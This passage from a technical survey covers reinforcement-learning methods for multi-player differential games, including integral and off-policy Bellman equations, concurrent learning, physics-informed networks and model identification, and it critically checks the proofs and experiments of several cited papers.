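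Vamvoudakis and colleagues removed the drift from the critic law in the zero-sum case by using the integral Bellman equation. Let Δφ = φ(x(t)) − φ(x(t − T)), m = 1 + ΔφᵀΔφ and s = Δφ/m. The critic law becomes

$$\frac{d\hat W_c}{dt} = -\frac{a}{m}\,s\,\Bigl(\Delta\varphi^{T}\hat W_c + \int_{t-T}^{t} r\,d\tau\Bigr),$$

which requires only measured states and costs. The controller's actor follows

$$\frac{d\hat W_a}{dt} = -\alpha\Bigl[F_2\hat W_a - T F_1\,s^{T}\hat W_c - \frac{1}{4m}\,D(x)\,\hat W_a\,s^{T}\hat W_c\Bigr], \qquad D = \nabla\varphi\, g R^{-1}g^{T}\nabla\varphi^{T},$$

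where α, F_1 and F_2 are gains that the designer chooses. The first term pulls the actor's weights towards zero, and the second makes them respond to the critic. The third is there for the proof, where it cancels a product of critic and actor errors that could have either sign. The disturbance has a third network with a similar law. The actors still need their input dynamics, as in policy iteration. In a nonzero-sum game, the proof calls for one correction of the third kind for every player whose cost includes this control.

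*Multi-player non-zero-sum games* simulates one nonlinear and one linear game with known dynamics, adding probing noise that decays exponentially. Vamvoudakis's thesis also reports results for a zero-sum game with known dynamics, based on a linear model of an F-16 aircraft subject to wind gusts. The model has three state variables and therefore six quadratic weights. After 300 seconds, all six were within 5% of the corresponding entries of the exact Riccati matrix. However, the thesis's basis contains each cross term once, so the ideal weight of a cross term such as x_1x_2 is twice the matrix entry. The learned cross-term weights were therefore close to ideal only if the program used doubled terms such as 2x_1x_2 instead.

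The same aircraft without the gusts needed 800 seconds. Vamvoudakis concludes from this difference that a critic learns faster when the controller has an opponent. One pair of runs is weak evidence, and the game also had a second source of probing noise, on the disturbance, which could explain the difference by itself.

### Errors that end in a region

The proofs for these methods show that the errors are uniformly ultimately bounded. A signal ζ(t) has this property if, for every initial value in some bounded set, there are a bound B and a time after which ‖ζ(t)‖ ≤ B. The errors therefore need not keep shrinking once they are within the bound.

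A one-dimensional error shows where the region comes from. If dζ/dt = −λζ + d, where the disturbance d never exceeds δ in size, then ζ decays until it is about δ/λ and may stay there for ever. The proofs for games apply the same reasoning to a Lyapunov function L, a single number that measures all the errors together. In the concurrent-learning method of Kamalapurkar and colleagues, L is the sum of the players' equilibrium values at the current state and the squared errors of all the critic and actor weights. Let Z be the list of the state and all the weight errors. The proof establishes an inequality of the form

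$$\frac{dL}{dt} \le -c\,\|Z\|^2 + b ,$$

so L falls whenever ‖Z‖ exceeds √(b/c). The state remains bounded and the strategies end up in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium strategies. A small neighbourhood would make this almost as good as convergence, so everything depends on b.

Even when the basis can represent the value functions exactly, b does not vanish. In the bound that Kamalapurkar and colleagues derive, some terms are proportional to the size of the ideal weights and remain when every approximation error is zero. The gains must also satisfy inequalities that involve bounds on those unknown weights, and the region in which the trajectories stay must be fixed before the gains are chosen.

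In the zero-sum proof of Vamvoudakis and colleagues, the bound is always at least as large as the ideal weights, so an actor with all-zero weights, which applies no control, satisfies it. The printed actor law drives the weights to zero once the state has come to rest, because s and D are then zero and the law reduces to dŴ_a/dt = −αF_2Ŵ_a. With the paper's gains, α = 1 and F_2 = 10, the weights shrink by more than 99% in half a second. The paper nevertheless reports final actor weights identical to the critic's, which does not follow from this law after the probing noise has died away.

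The linear test in the same paper also measures the distance to the wrong solution. The stated cost function divides the control penalty by T = 0.01, making it 100 times larger, but the "optimal" weights used for comparison solve the game with the undivided penalty.

Kamalapurkar, Klotz and Dixon (2014), in *Concurrent Learning-based Approximate Feedback-Nash Equilibrium Solution*, point out that the earlier proofs leave probing noise out of the stability analysis, although the simulations depend on it. There is no known way to compute a signal that guarantees persistence of excitation for a nonlinear system, so designers find one by trial and error in simulation.

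### Checking the equations where the state has not been

Concurrent learning replaces most of the probing. A player that has a model can compute the Bellman residual at any state, whether or not the system has ever visited it. Kamalapurkar and colleagues use this to update each critic from the current state and from M preselected states x_1, …, x_M together:

$$\frac{d\hat W_i}{dt} = -\eta_1\Gamma_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\rho_i}\,e_i \;-\; \frac{\eta_2}{M}\,\Gamma_i\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma_i^{k}}{\rho_i^{k}}\,e_i^{k}.$$

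The superscript k marks quantities computed at x_k, the η's are gains, and ρ_i = 1 + ν_iσ_iᵀΓ_iσ_i is a normalisation with constant ν_i > 0. The matrix Γ_i also adapts, which makes the update a recursive form of least squares that gradually forgets old data.

A rank condition then replaces persistence of excitation. The vectors σ_i^k at the preselected states must together determine all the weights, with some margin, at every moment. In the planar game, three preselected states in different directions determine all three quadratic weights without the system having to move, whereas a single trajectory at a lopsided equilibrium determines only one combination of them. The players can check the rank condition while they learn but cannot guarantee it beforehand, because the σ_i^k change with the strategies.

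The 2013 version of the method assumes known dynamics. The 2014 version allows an unknown drift, but only of the form f(x) = Y(x)θ, where the players know the nonlinear functions in Y and estimate the constants θ. They store past states and controls, estimate the state's velocity at each stored point by smoothing the readings before and after it, and fit θ to the stored data along with the current measurements. The stored data need only be varied enough to determine θ.

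Kamalapurkar and colleagues tested the 2014 version on the nonlinear game from *Multi-player non-zero-sum games*. The state has two variables, each of the two players has one control, and the input dynamics are g_1 = (0, cos 2x_1 + 2) and g_2 = (0, sin 4x_1² + 2). The drift contains six unknown constants. Without control, the system is unstable near the origin, but the starting weights, all equal to 3, already stabilise it there. The critics used the basis x_1², x_1x_2, x_2² and 25 preselected states on a 5 × 5 grid, with no probing noise. The table compares the final weights with the exact ones.

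| | x_1² | x_1x_2 | x_2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, exact | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 1, critic | 0.5021 | −0.0159 | 0.9942 |
| Player 1, actor | 0.4970 | −0.0137 | 0.9810 |
| Player 2, exact | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Player 2, critic | 0.2510 | −0.0074 | 0.4968 |
| Player 2, actor | 0.2485 | −0.0055 | 0.4872 |

Both learned value functions are within about 1.3% of the exact ones at every state. The players' controls respond too weakly to x_2, by about 2% for player 1 and 2.6% for player 2. Part of this error comes from the actor law, which pulls the actor's weights towards the critic's with gain 10 and towards zero with gain 0.1. These two terms alone would settle the actor's weights at 10/10.1, or 99%, of the critic's, which is the ratio in the x_1² column. The final error is far smaller than the theorem guarantees.

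Two features make this an easy test. First, the game uses a "converse" construction, in which the designer chooses the value functions and then builds a drift that makes them exact. The three basis functions can therefore represent the value functions exactly, so the experiment does not test approximation. Kamalapurkar and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good basis generally takes prior knowledge or trial and error. Second, player 1's running cost is exactly twice player 2's, so both players want the same outcome and the game is a control problem with two actuators. The experiment shows that the method can solve the equations in two dimensions while estimating the drift, but it does not test the method on players with different aims.

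### One critic per player

The actor's ideal weights equal the critic's, so a player can drop the actor and compute its control directly from the critic's gradient, which halves the number of weights. *Data-Based Reinforcement Learning for Nonzero-Sum Games With Unknown Drift Dynamics* does this for nonlinear games, combining the integral equation with one critic per player. It gives an offline update law and an online one that uses experience replay to speed up convergence. It again guarantees uniform ultimate boundedness, here of the critic weights. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also omit the actors, in multiplayer games whose controls have hard limits, and use additional networks to learn the unknown part of the dynamics.

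With a single set of weights, the starting point matters more. In the scalar game with a = 5 and q = 9, suppose both players use the same weight p for value and control, and reduce the residual by gradient steps at the preselected state x = 1. The residual is 9 + 10p − 3p², which vanishes at p = 4.07 and p = −0.74. The factor σ = 10 − 4p changes sign at p = 2.5, and the two gains stabilise the system only above this value. Weights that start above 2.5 go to the shared equilibrium at 4.07, while weights that start below 2.5 go to −0.74, where both players push the state away from the origin. The residual is zero at both values, so a small residual is not evidence of an equilibrium unless the players also check stability.

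### How the basis grows with the state

The experiments above have two or three state variables. The number of monomials of degree d in n variables is the binomial coefficient C(n + d − 1, d), which grows quickly with n. With ten variables there are 55 quadratic and 715 quartic monomials, so each player's critic needs 770 weights, even without odd-degree terms. Adding an actor for each player doubles the number of weights.

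| State variables | Quadratic | Quartic | Weights per critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| 10 | 55 | 715 | 770 |
| 20 | 210 | 8,855 | 9,065 |
| 113 | 6,441 | 7,160,245 | 7,166,686 |

A computer can easily solve a regression with 770 unknowns, but collecting at least 770 linearly independent samples for every evaluation is much harder. Players with the same basis can share these samples, so adding players increases the amount of data needed only a little compared with adding state variables.

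With concurrent learning, the system does not have to visit the states, but the designer still has to choose them. In ten dimensions, a grid with five values per axis, like the one in the two-dimensional experiment, would have about 9.8 million points, although 770 well-placed points are enough in principle. Each player's matrix Γ_i would also have almost 300,000 distinct entries, all of which have to be updated while the system runs.

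### Physics-informed networks

Deep networks train all their layers, so they learn their basis functions instead of fixing them in advance. A physics-informed neural network is trained with a loss that includes the residual of a differential equation at sampled points. When that equation is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, the residual is a Bellman residual like the one above. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, so linear least squares does not apply and the Lyapunov proofs for fixed bases do not carry over.

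Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Value Iteration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to several agents that maximise one shared, discounted reward. One value network sees the whole state during training. Each agent has its own policy network, which uses only that agent's observations and the length of the time step. Training the policies does not require the input dynamics, because the agents adjust the probabilities of actions they have tried according to an "advantage",

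$$A(x,u) = r(x,u) + \nabla V(x)^{T}f(x,u) - \rho V(x),$$

where f(x, u) now stands for the whole right-hand side of the dynamics and ρ is the discount rate. This is the Bellman residual again, now serving as a score for each action.

The method assumes a deterministic system with Lipschitz dynamics, a bounded Lipschitz reward and compact, convex control sets. It does not require the drift or input dynamics to be known in advance, and the controls may enter nonlinearly. To allow this, it trains two more networks to predict the next state and the reward.

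Wang and colleagues found that a small residual did not ensure an accurate gradient, and added a step called value gradient iteration. With F(x, u) for the state after a short time Δt, it trains the gradient of the value network to match

$$\nabla r(x,u)\,\Delta t + e^{-\rho\Delta t}\,\nabla F(x,u)^{T}\,\nabla V(F(x,u)).$$

The first term is the immediate effect of a change in the state on the reward, and the second propagates the gradient back from the next state. A third loss fits the value itself to the one-step reward plus the discounted value of the next state, because the gradient determines V only up to a constant.

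Their convergence theorem says that repeating this update shrinks errors in the gradient, provided that the derivative of the dynamics is bounded. The proof bounds the error factor per step by

$$\beta = e^{-\rho\Delta t}(1+L\,\Delta t),$$

where L is the bound on the derivative, and concludes that β < 1 for small Δt. That is true only if L is smaller than the discount rate. Otherwise short steps make β larger than 1. With ρ = 0.95 and the drift dx/dt = 5x from the scalar game, an error in the gradient grows by about 4% per step of 0.01 seconds. The theorem therefore fails for strongly unstable systems, which are the ones that most need control. It also treats the gradient at the next state as if it were the gradient at the current state. Even where the iteration converges, its limit lacks the term for how the gradient changes along the motion.

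The experiments are more encouraging. The first uses a pair of damped oscillators with four state variables, two agents and an exact solution. Value gradient iteration kept the absolute error in the gradient below 0.02 almost everywhere, whereas the error often exceeded 0.08 without it. A fixed basis would be far smaller on this problem, since the exact value function can be written with 10 quadratic weights and the network has more than 17,000.

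The other tests are too large for a monomial basis. Two come from a standard set of particle tasks, in which agents spread out over landmarks or chase a prey that moves at random. Six use simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo, with the joints of one body divided among up to six agents. The largest has 113 state variables. Its value network has about 31,000 weights, whereas a basis of quadratic and quartic monomials would need more than seven million. Wang and colleagues varied the time between decisions at random, from 0.01 to 0.09 seconds in the robot tasks. Their method earned the highest average reward in all eight tests, over five random seeds each. The methods it beat include integral policy iteration, which, like integral reinforcement learning, evaluates strategies from rewards accumulated over an interval.

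These robot and particle tasks have no known solutions, so the rewards can be used to compare the methods but not to measure how far each was from the optimum. All the tasks are also cooperative. With one shared reward there is a single value function and a single equation, so the coupling between value functions that makes nonzero-sum games hard does not arise. Wang and colleagues leave competitive and mixed-motive games to future work.

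Physics-informed networks have been applied to players with different costs, but with known dynamics. *Value Approximation for Two-Player General-Sum Differential Games with State Constraints* (Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues, 2023) studies two-player games with vehicles and drones over a finite horizon. The value functions have 5, 9 or 13 inputs, made up of the players' joint state and the time. Each player must avoid collisions, which makes the value jump to infinity at the edge of the safe states. A network trained only on the residual can miss such a jump. The paper illustrates this with the equation dv/dx = δ(x) on the interval from −1 to 1, where v(1) = 0 and δ is zero except for an infinitely sharp peak at x = 0. The solution steps from −1 to 0 at the origin. Random sample points almost never hit x = 0, so the wrong answer v = 0 has zero residual at the sampled points.

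Adding equilibrium trajectories to the training data was the remedy that worked best. These trajectories come from Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that gives each player's control as a function of time from one starting state. They are open-loop plans, which generally differ from feedback strategies in a nonzero-sum game. Zhang and colleagues found that the open-loop and feedback values were similar on their test cases, which supports the method there but not in general. They also found that a network with a small average error in the value can still steer the vehicles into collisions, because the control depends on the value's gradient. A second remedy, the epigraph technique, adds a dimension to the state so that the value becomes continuous. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) applies this technique to multi-agent learning.

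## Learning when the input dynamics are unknown too

In the car example, rain changes both the drift and the factor aC_f/I on the steering correction. A steering controller that still uses the dry-road factor computes the wrong control, however well it has learned its value function. The players then know neither the drift f nor the input dynamics g_j. To learn how their controls affect the system, they must apply controls that differ from their current strategies, but this disturbs the integral equation they learn from.

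### How probing noise biases the estimates

Suppose that each player j applies μ_j(x) + e_j, where e_j is a probing signal that it generates itself. Along the trajectory, player i's value then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -\,r_i(x,\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N) + \nabla V_i^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j(x)\,e_j .$$

The integral Bellman equation sets the decrease in V_i over an interval equal to the cost of the strategies, and it has no counterpart to the last term. The noise changes the recorded states, and the algorithm wrongly treats that change as an effect of the strategies.

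In the scalar game dx/dt = 5x + u_1 + u_2, with running costs 9x² + u_i² and controls u_i = −6x, each player's true value is 3.21x². Suppose player 1 adds a constant 1 to its control for a tenth of a second, starting from x = 1. The state then ends at 0.569, compared with 0.497 without the added constant. Player 2 accumulates a cost of 2.66 and estimates its value coefficient by solving p(1 − 0.569²) = 2.66. This gives p ≈ 3.94, which is 22% too high, although player 2 added no noise. Player 1's measured cost includes its noisy control, and its estimate is 2.74.

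Noise that alternates in sign does not fix this. The state moves in the direction of recent noise, so the two remain correlated, and the cost of the noise depends on its square. *A model free approach for continuous-time optimal tracking control* (2025) finds such a squared term, the integral of eᵀRe, in a method for one player on a linear system, and avoids it by learning off-policy.

Players who know the input dynamics can add the missing term back, because they also know their own probing signals. In the example, the term raises the coefficient of p from 0.677 to 0.829, so p is again 2.66/0.829 = 3.21. *Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Inverse-Optimal Design* (2026), a single-player method, instead bounds the term and includes it in the residual. This is simpler, but the bound grows with the strength of the probing.

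### The off-policy equation

Players who do not know g_j can treat the missing term as one more unknown. Let u_j be the controls that the players actually applied, and let μ_j be any strategies they want to evaluate. Writing u_j as μ_j + (u_j − μ_j) and integrating gives

$$V_i(x(t)) - V_i(x(t+T)) + \int_t^{t+T}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}(x)^{T}(u_j-\mu_j)\,d\tau = \int_t^{t+T} r_i(x,\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N)\,d\tau, \qquad w_{ij} = g_j^{T}\nabla V_i .$$

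Neither f nor any g_j appears separately. The unknowns are V_i and the functions w_i1, …, w_iN, and one of these functions gives the improved strategy directly:

$$\mu_i'(x) = -\tfrac12 R_{ii}^{-1}\,w_{ii}(x).$$

A player that solves the equation therefore evaluates the old strategy and finds the new one in one step. *Online Adaptive Optimal Control Algorithm Based on Synchronous Integral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same substitution for one player, where there is only one w.

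Probing supplies the missing information about the input dynamics. Without it, data collected with gains of 6 cannot distinguish the scalar game from the system dx/dt = −x + 0.5u_1 + 0.5u_2. When player 1 probes, the state after 0.1 seconds is 0.569 in the scalar game and 0.533 in the alternative. An interval without probing gives p = 3.21 for both systems. With data from both intervals, the off-policy equation gives the correct new gains, 3.21 for the scalar game and 1.61 for the alternative.

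With several players, player i needs only w_ii for its own strategy, but it must also estimate w_ij for every other player j to subtract the effect of their probing. N players thus have N value functions and N² functions w_ij to learn. If all the controls entered the system through the same g, every w_ij would equal w_ii and the extra unknowns would disappear. At least one early off-policy method for nonzero-sum games relies on this assumption. It does not hold for the car, because steering and uneven braking act on the car with different strengths and in different directions.

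### Learning many strategies from one record

The equation holds for any μ_j, whatever controls produced the data. The players can therefore run policy iteration on a fixed record:

1. They choose an admissible set of strategies μ_j⁽⁰⁾, apply u_j = μ_j⁽⁰⁾ + e_j, and record the state and all the controls over many intervals.
2. In round k, each player computes from the record the cost that the strategies μ_j⁽ᵏ⁾ would have incurred in the recorded states, and the gaps u_j − μ_j⁽ᵏ⁾.
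3. Each player fits V_i and the functions w_ij to the off-policy equation.
4. Each player computes μ_i⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ from w_ii and tells the others. They return to step 2 with the same record.

In the earlier method, the players added no noise to their inputs and had to drive the system again after each change of strategy. This method drives the system with the same behaviour policies until learning ends, and computes the later strategies without applying them during that time.

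For nonlinear systems, Song, Lewis and Wei (2017) did the fit with neural networks in *Off-Policy Integral Reinforcement Learning Method*. Each player has a critic network for its value and an action network for its control, and gradient descent adjusts both sets of weights at once. They analysed the convergence of the weights, proved that the closed-loop system is asymptotically stable and that a Nash equilibrium exists, and tested the method in simulation. Since there is no general existence theorem for nonlinear nonzero-sum games, their equilibrium result can apply only to games that meet the paper's assumptions.

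A fixed record covers only the states that the behaviour strategy visited. If an improved strategy would take a nonlinear system to other states, the networks have to extrapolate its value there. In a linear game, data from a small region are enough in principle, because the same matrices describe the whole state space.

### What "completely model-free" still assumes

The formula for the improved strategy holds only if the controls enter the dynamics linearly and the costs are quadratic in the controls. *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning for N-Player Stochastic Differential Games with Exploratory Policies* (Liu, 2026) drops the linear form and lets players with randomised strategies learn from exploratory data, but it uses a different notion of equilibrium. Each player evaluates its future as if its opponents would hold their current actions until the end of the game, whereas opponents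 in a feedback Nash equilibrium react to the state. Liu points out that the learned responses do not solve the standard Nash problem and may not be consistent with any single joint distribution of actions.

Every player must also measure the full state, which is hard when the state is a function of position, such as the temperature along a rod. For such systems, Ren, Dai and colleagues, in *Off-policy integral reinforcement learning algorithm in dealing with nonzero sum game*, convert the partial differential equation into a high-order system of ordinary differential equations, so that the state has finitely many coordinates. For linear games in discrete time with finitely many stages, *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) uses recorded inputs and outputs instead of states.

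In step 2, a player needs its cost function as a formula, because it has to evaluate strategies that nobody has applied. Measurements of the total cost alone are not enough. The initial strategies must be admissible, as in any policy iteration, and the probing must not drive the machine into dangerous states.

The least obvious assumption is that the players share their records and announce every strategy update, because each regression uses every player's applied controls and current strategy. *Linear-Quadratic Discrete-Time Dynamic Games with Unknown Dynamics* criticizes an earlier data-driven method for similarly requiring the players to cooperate and schedule experiments. The players' probing signals must also differ. If players 1 and 2 in the scalar game always add the same noise, the data determine only the sum of w_i1 and w_i2, and neither player can compute its new gain. One engineer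 who designs all the controllers can easily meet these requirements, but competing firms would have to reveal their strategies to each other in order to learn.

### Nash Q-learning for linear games

In discrete time, a Q-function gives the total cost of applying a certain control now and following a fixed strategy afterwards. In continuous time, a control that lasts only an instant has no effect on the total, so Wang and colleagues add the Hamiltonian to the value:

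$$Q_i(x,u_1,\dots,u_N) = V_i(x) + H_i(x,u_1,\dots,u_N).$$

For a linear game with quadratic costs, Q_i is a quadratic form in the state and all the controls, and its matrix contains the improved strategy. In the scalar game with input factors b_j, for example, the entry of player 1's matrix that pairs u_1 with x is b_1p_1, and the entry for u_1² is R_11. Dividing the first by the second gives player 1's new gain. Wang and colleagues credit Vamvoudakis with a model-free version for deterministic linear games. They credit Li and colleagues with an off-policy version that reuses its data.

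The version of Wang and colleagues, from November 2026, applies to the same games with noise and jumps as their integral method. The learning equation is

$$x_t^{T}P_ix_t - \mathbb{E}\bigl[x_{t+T}^{T}P_ix_{t+T}\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\int_t^{t+T}\bigl[Q_i(x,u)-Q_i(x,\mu)\bigr]d\tau = \mathbb{E}\int_t^{t+T} r_i(x,u)\,d\tau .$$

The bracketed term serves as the gap term, since it vanishes when the applied controls u equal the evaluated controls μ. The right-hand side contains the cost of the applied controls, unlike in the off-policy equation above, so a player could measure this cost without knowing its own cost function.

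Because the noise depends on the controls, strategy improvement in the integral method needed every coefficient except the drift matrix. Here, the learned matrix includes the effects of that noise. Its entry for u_1² is R_11 plus the expected cost of the noise that player 1's control adds, and the entries that pair u_1 with u_2 contain the coupling between the players. The players find all the new gains by solving one joint linear system built from these entries, so they need neither the coefficients nor the jump rate. However, they must share parts of their Q-matrices in each round.

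The algorithm collects one batch of data under the initial gains plus bounded probing noise. Without the noise, the controls would be linear functions of the state, and the regression could not separate their effects. Reusing the batch saves experiments, but the regression matrix depends on the strategies under evaluation, so data that are informative in the first iteration may not be in the tenth. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the matrix's smallest singular value stays above a fixed positive number for every strategy in the region that the iteration can reach. Under that assumption and with exact expected values, the method produces the same matrices as their policy iteration and has the same local convergence guarantee.

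They compared the two methods on their game with a two-dimensional state. Q-learning stopped after 16 updates, one more than the partly model-based method.

| Learned gains (u = Kx) | Integral policy iteration | Off-policy Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | −1.265, 0.534 | −1.281, 0.555 |
| Player 2 | 0.486, −0.928 | 0.479, −0.916 |

The gains differ by about 2% for player 1 and 1.3% for player 2. The two sequences would be identical if the expectations were exact, so the gap measures numerical and sampling error. Both runs started from zero gains, which were already stabilising, so the test does not show how well the method works when stabilising initial gains are hard to find.

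### Identifying the model while learning

The players can also estimate the dynamics and use the estimate in place of f or g_j. An actor-critic-identifier method does this by adding an identifier to each player's actor and critic, and all of them adapt while the system runs.

Johnson and colleagues designed such a method for N players on a nonlinear system. Their identifier predicts the state x̂ by

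$$\frac{d\hat x}{dt} = \hat W_f^{T}\sigma(\hat V_f^{T}\hat x) + g_1u_1 + g_2u_2 + \mu ,$$

written here for two players. The first term is a neural network that stands in for the drift. Here μ is not a strategy but a feedback term, which grows with the gap between measured and predicted state and also accumulates that gap and its sign over time. This forces the prediction to follow the measurements even if the network is imperfect or a disturbance acts on the system. The critics then use the predicted velocity in their Bellman residuals, with least-squares updates, and the actors follow a gradient law.

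The method assumes that the players know g_1 and g_2, so the dynamics are only partly unknown, although the abstract calls them "unknown dynamics". The velocity estimate is reliable mainly along the actual trajectory, where the feedback corrects it. To check their equations at states the system has not visited, as in concurrent learning, the players need an identifier whose parameters converge.

### Games on a communication graph

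Identification becomes demanding with many players, but in a large network most players affect only a few others. A differential graphical game represents this with a graph whose arrows show which players influence or send information to which others.

Kamalapurkar, Klotz and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based reinforcement learning in differential graphical games*, apply the idea to vehicles that keep a formation around a moving leader. Each agent has its own state, dx_i/dt = f_i(x_i) + g_i(x_i)u_i, and penalises its tracking error

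$$e_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\bigl((x_i-x_j)-x_{dij}\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the agents it listens to and possibly the leader, a_ij is the weight of each link, and x_dij is the desired displacement from agent j. The usual cost on control effort would make every total infinite, since following a moving leader takes effort for ever. They penalise instead the difference between an agent's control and the control that would hold its place relative to its neighbours. Such a control has to exist, which they verify for wheeled robots that all share one steering angle.

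Agent i's value can depend on agents other than its neighbours. Suppose agent 1 receives information from the leader, agent 2 from agent 1, and agent 3 from agent 2. Agent 3's error depends on agent 2's action, which depends on agent 2's error and therefore on agent 1. Agent 3's value function thus takes the errors of all three agents as inputs, along with its own state. With two state variables per agent, agent 3's value function has eight inputs and agent 1's has four, so a quadratic basis needs 36 functions for agent 3 and 10 for agent 1. If agent 1 also received information from agent 3, all three value functions would depend on every error. The graph simplifies the game only where influence flows one way, and each agent needs information from its "extended neighbours", which are all the agents that can reach it along the arrows.

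### Sparse identification

Guo and colleagues combine a graph with an identifier that learns both the drift and the input dynamics. Player i's part of the state follows

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_i) + \sum_{j\in N_i}h_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \sum_{j\in N_i\cup\{i\}}g_{ij}(x_i,x_j)\,u_j ,$$

where N_i is the set of its neighbours. The players know the graph and a set of basis functions for every term, and they estimate the constant coefficients θ_i. Leaving out the terms for non-neighbours shortens the list. With 20 players, two neighbours each and five basis functions per term, a player estimates 30 coefficients instead of 200.

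Like the critic, the identifier uses integrals, so it never differentiates a measurement. Over a short window, the change in the state equals the integral of the basis functions times θ_i. Each player stores M such windows and moves its estimate along the gradient of the total squared prediction error. If the stored windows together determine θ_i, the estimate converges exponentially. This condition, called finite excitation, requires the data to be rich only once.

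The critic then uses the estimated input dynamics Ĝ to correct the probing bias. Its regression vector is

$$\Delta\varphi_i = \varphi_i(x(t)) - \varphi_i(x(t-T)) - \int_{t-T}^{t}\nabla\varphi_i\,\hat G\,e\,d\tau ,$$

and the last term is the one that the on-policy equation leaves out. An error in Ĝ leaves a residual bias, which shrinks as the identifier converges. Guo and colleagues prove that the state and the weight errors are uniformly ultimately bounded, but this part still requires persistence of excitation for the critic. The critics also take the global state as input, so only the identifier benefits from the graph.

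They tested the method on the nonlinear two-player game with the exact value functions 0.5x_1² + x_2² and 0.25x_1² + 0.5x_2², on which Kamalapurkar and colleagues had tested concurrent learning. The identifier had eight coefficients to find and stored 20 windows of 0.3 seconds each, sampled 0.05 seconds apart. After 20 seconds, the critics' weights were (0.4993, 0.0004, 1.0007) and (0.2497, 0.0002, 0.5003). The errors were about 10⁻⁴ in the input coefficients and 10⁻³ in the drift. Guo and colleagues then reran several earlier methods from their authors' code:

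| Method | Critic networks for N players | Learning time | Weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | N | 300 s | 10⁻³ |
| Sun and colleagues, first algorithm | N² + N | 100 s | 10⁻² |
| Sun and colleagues, second algorithm | 2N | 200 s | 10⁻³ |
| Synchronous integral Q-learning | 3N | 80 s | 10⁻³ |
| Guo and colleagues | N | 20 s | 10⁻³ |

Sun and colleagues developed their algorithms for games that model the immune system. The fourth method comes from *Online Adaptive Optimal Control Algorithm Based on Synchronous Integral Reinforcement Learning*. The first immune-system algorithm uses N² + N networks, as many as there are value functions and functions w_ij above.

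Much of the fourfold speedup over the next-fastest method comes from prior knowledge. The identifier was given the exact basis functions, including cos 2x_1 + 2 and sin 4x_1² + 2, and had to find only their coefficients, while the model-free methods were not given this information. Guo and colleagues count learning as finished when no weight changes by more than 0.001 in 0.1 seconds, but a slowly drifting weight can also meet this criterion, and they state it only for their own method. Their theorem does not explain the speed either. With the gain of 15 and the minimum data quality of 10⁻⁴ that they set, it guarantees only that the parameter error falls by about 3% in 20 seconds, so the actual data must have been far richer than the minimum. The test also could not show any benefit from sparsity, because the graph had only two players, who were each other's neighbours.

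### Two routes to the same strategies

A common objection to identifiers is that they add computation and an error that never quite vanishes. Guo and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that model-free methods with exploration noise are computationally heavy. For a linear game without noise, one can compare the amount of data each route requires. Over an interval, the change in the state is

$$x(t+T)-x(t) = A\int_t^{t+T}x\,d\tau + \sum_{j=1}^{N}B_j\int_t^{t+T}u_j\,d\tau ,$$

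which supplies one equation for every state variable, whereas a value regression gets one equation per interval for each player. The table gives the smallest number of intervals for n state variables and m controls in total.

| n, m | Known B_j, each round | Off-policy, all rounds | Q-learning, all rounds | Identify A and B_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 4, 2 | 10 | 18 | 21 | 6 |
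| 10, 5 | 55 | 105 | 120 | 15 |

Q-learning has more unknowns to estimate than the off-policy equation because it also estimates the entries that pair controls with controls, which the players already know in a noise-free game. When the noise depends on the controls, estimating those entries is the reason to use Q-learning, and an identifier would have to estimate the noise coefficients as well.

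In linear games, identification therefore needs much less data. It also lets the players solve the coupled Riccati equations on a computer, look for several equilibria and agree on one before acting on it. An off-policy learner finds whichever equilibrium its iteration reaches, if any. For nonlinear systems, which method is better depends on what the players know about the physics. An identifier with the wrong basis functions has an error that more data cannot remove. An off-policy method needs no basis for the drift, but it needs one for every V_i and w_ij, and a poor choice of these causes a similar error.

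The claimed saving in computation also depends on the number of stored windows, M, staying fixed. Guo and colleagues say that the computation per gradient step then grows in proportion to q, the number of coefficients, compared with q² for least squares. But each window gives only as many equations as the player has state variables, so M has to grow in proportion to q to determine every coefficient. The computation per step then grows like q² again, although the gradient step still avoids inverting a matrix.

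The methods also expose the system to different risks during learning. An off-policy learner runs one behaviour strategy throughout, and its designer can choose a cautious one. An actor-critic-identifier method controls the system with partly learned strategies from the start, while its model is still inaccurate.

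## When the iterations converge and when they fail

With one player and a linear system, policy iteration converges to the optimal policy from any stabilising initial policy. With several players, it may converge to one of several equilibria, alternate forever between strategies that are not equilibria, or produce strategies that no longer stabilise the system. Learning from data does not change this, because a learner that evaluates its strategies exactly takes the same steps as one with a full model.

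### Why a player's cost can rise

Suppose that the strategies μ_1, …, μ_N have the values V_1, …, V_N, and that all players switch at the same moment to their improved strategies μ_i⁺. If the new strategies stabilise the system, player i's cost from x_0 changes by

$$V_i^{+}(x_0)-V_i(x_0) = -\int_0^{\infty}(\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i)^{T}R_{ii}(\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i)\,dt + \int_0^{\infty}\sum_{j\ne i}\Bigl[\nabla V_i^{T}g_j(\mu_j^{+}-\mu_j)+\mu_j^{+T}R_{ij}\mu_j^{+}-\mu_j^{T}R_{ij}\mu_j\Bigr]dt ,$$

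with both integrals taken along the trajectory that the new strategies produce. The first integral is what player i saves by its own improvement. With one player it is the only term, so the cost never rises. The second integral is the effect of the other players' changes on player i. They chose those changes to lower their own costs, so it can have either sign.

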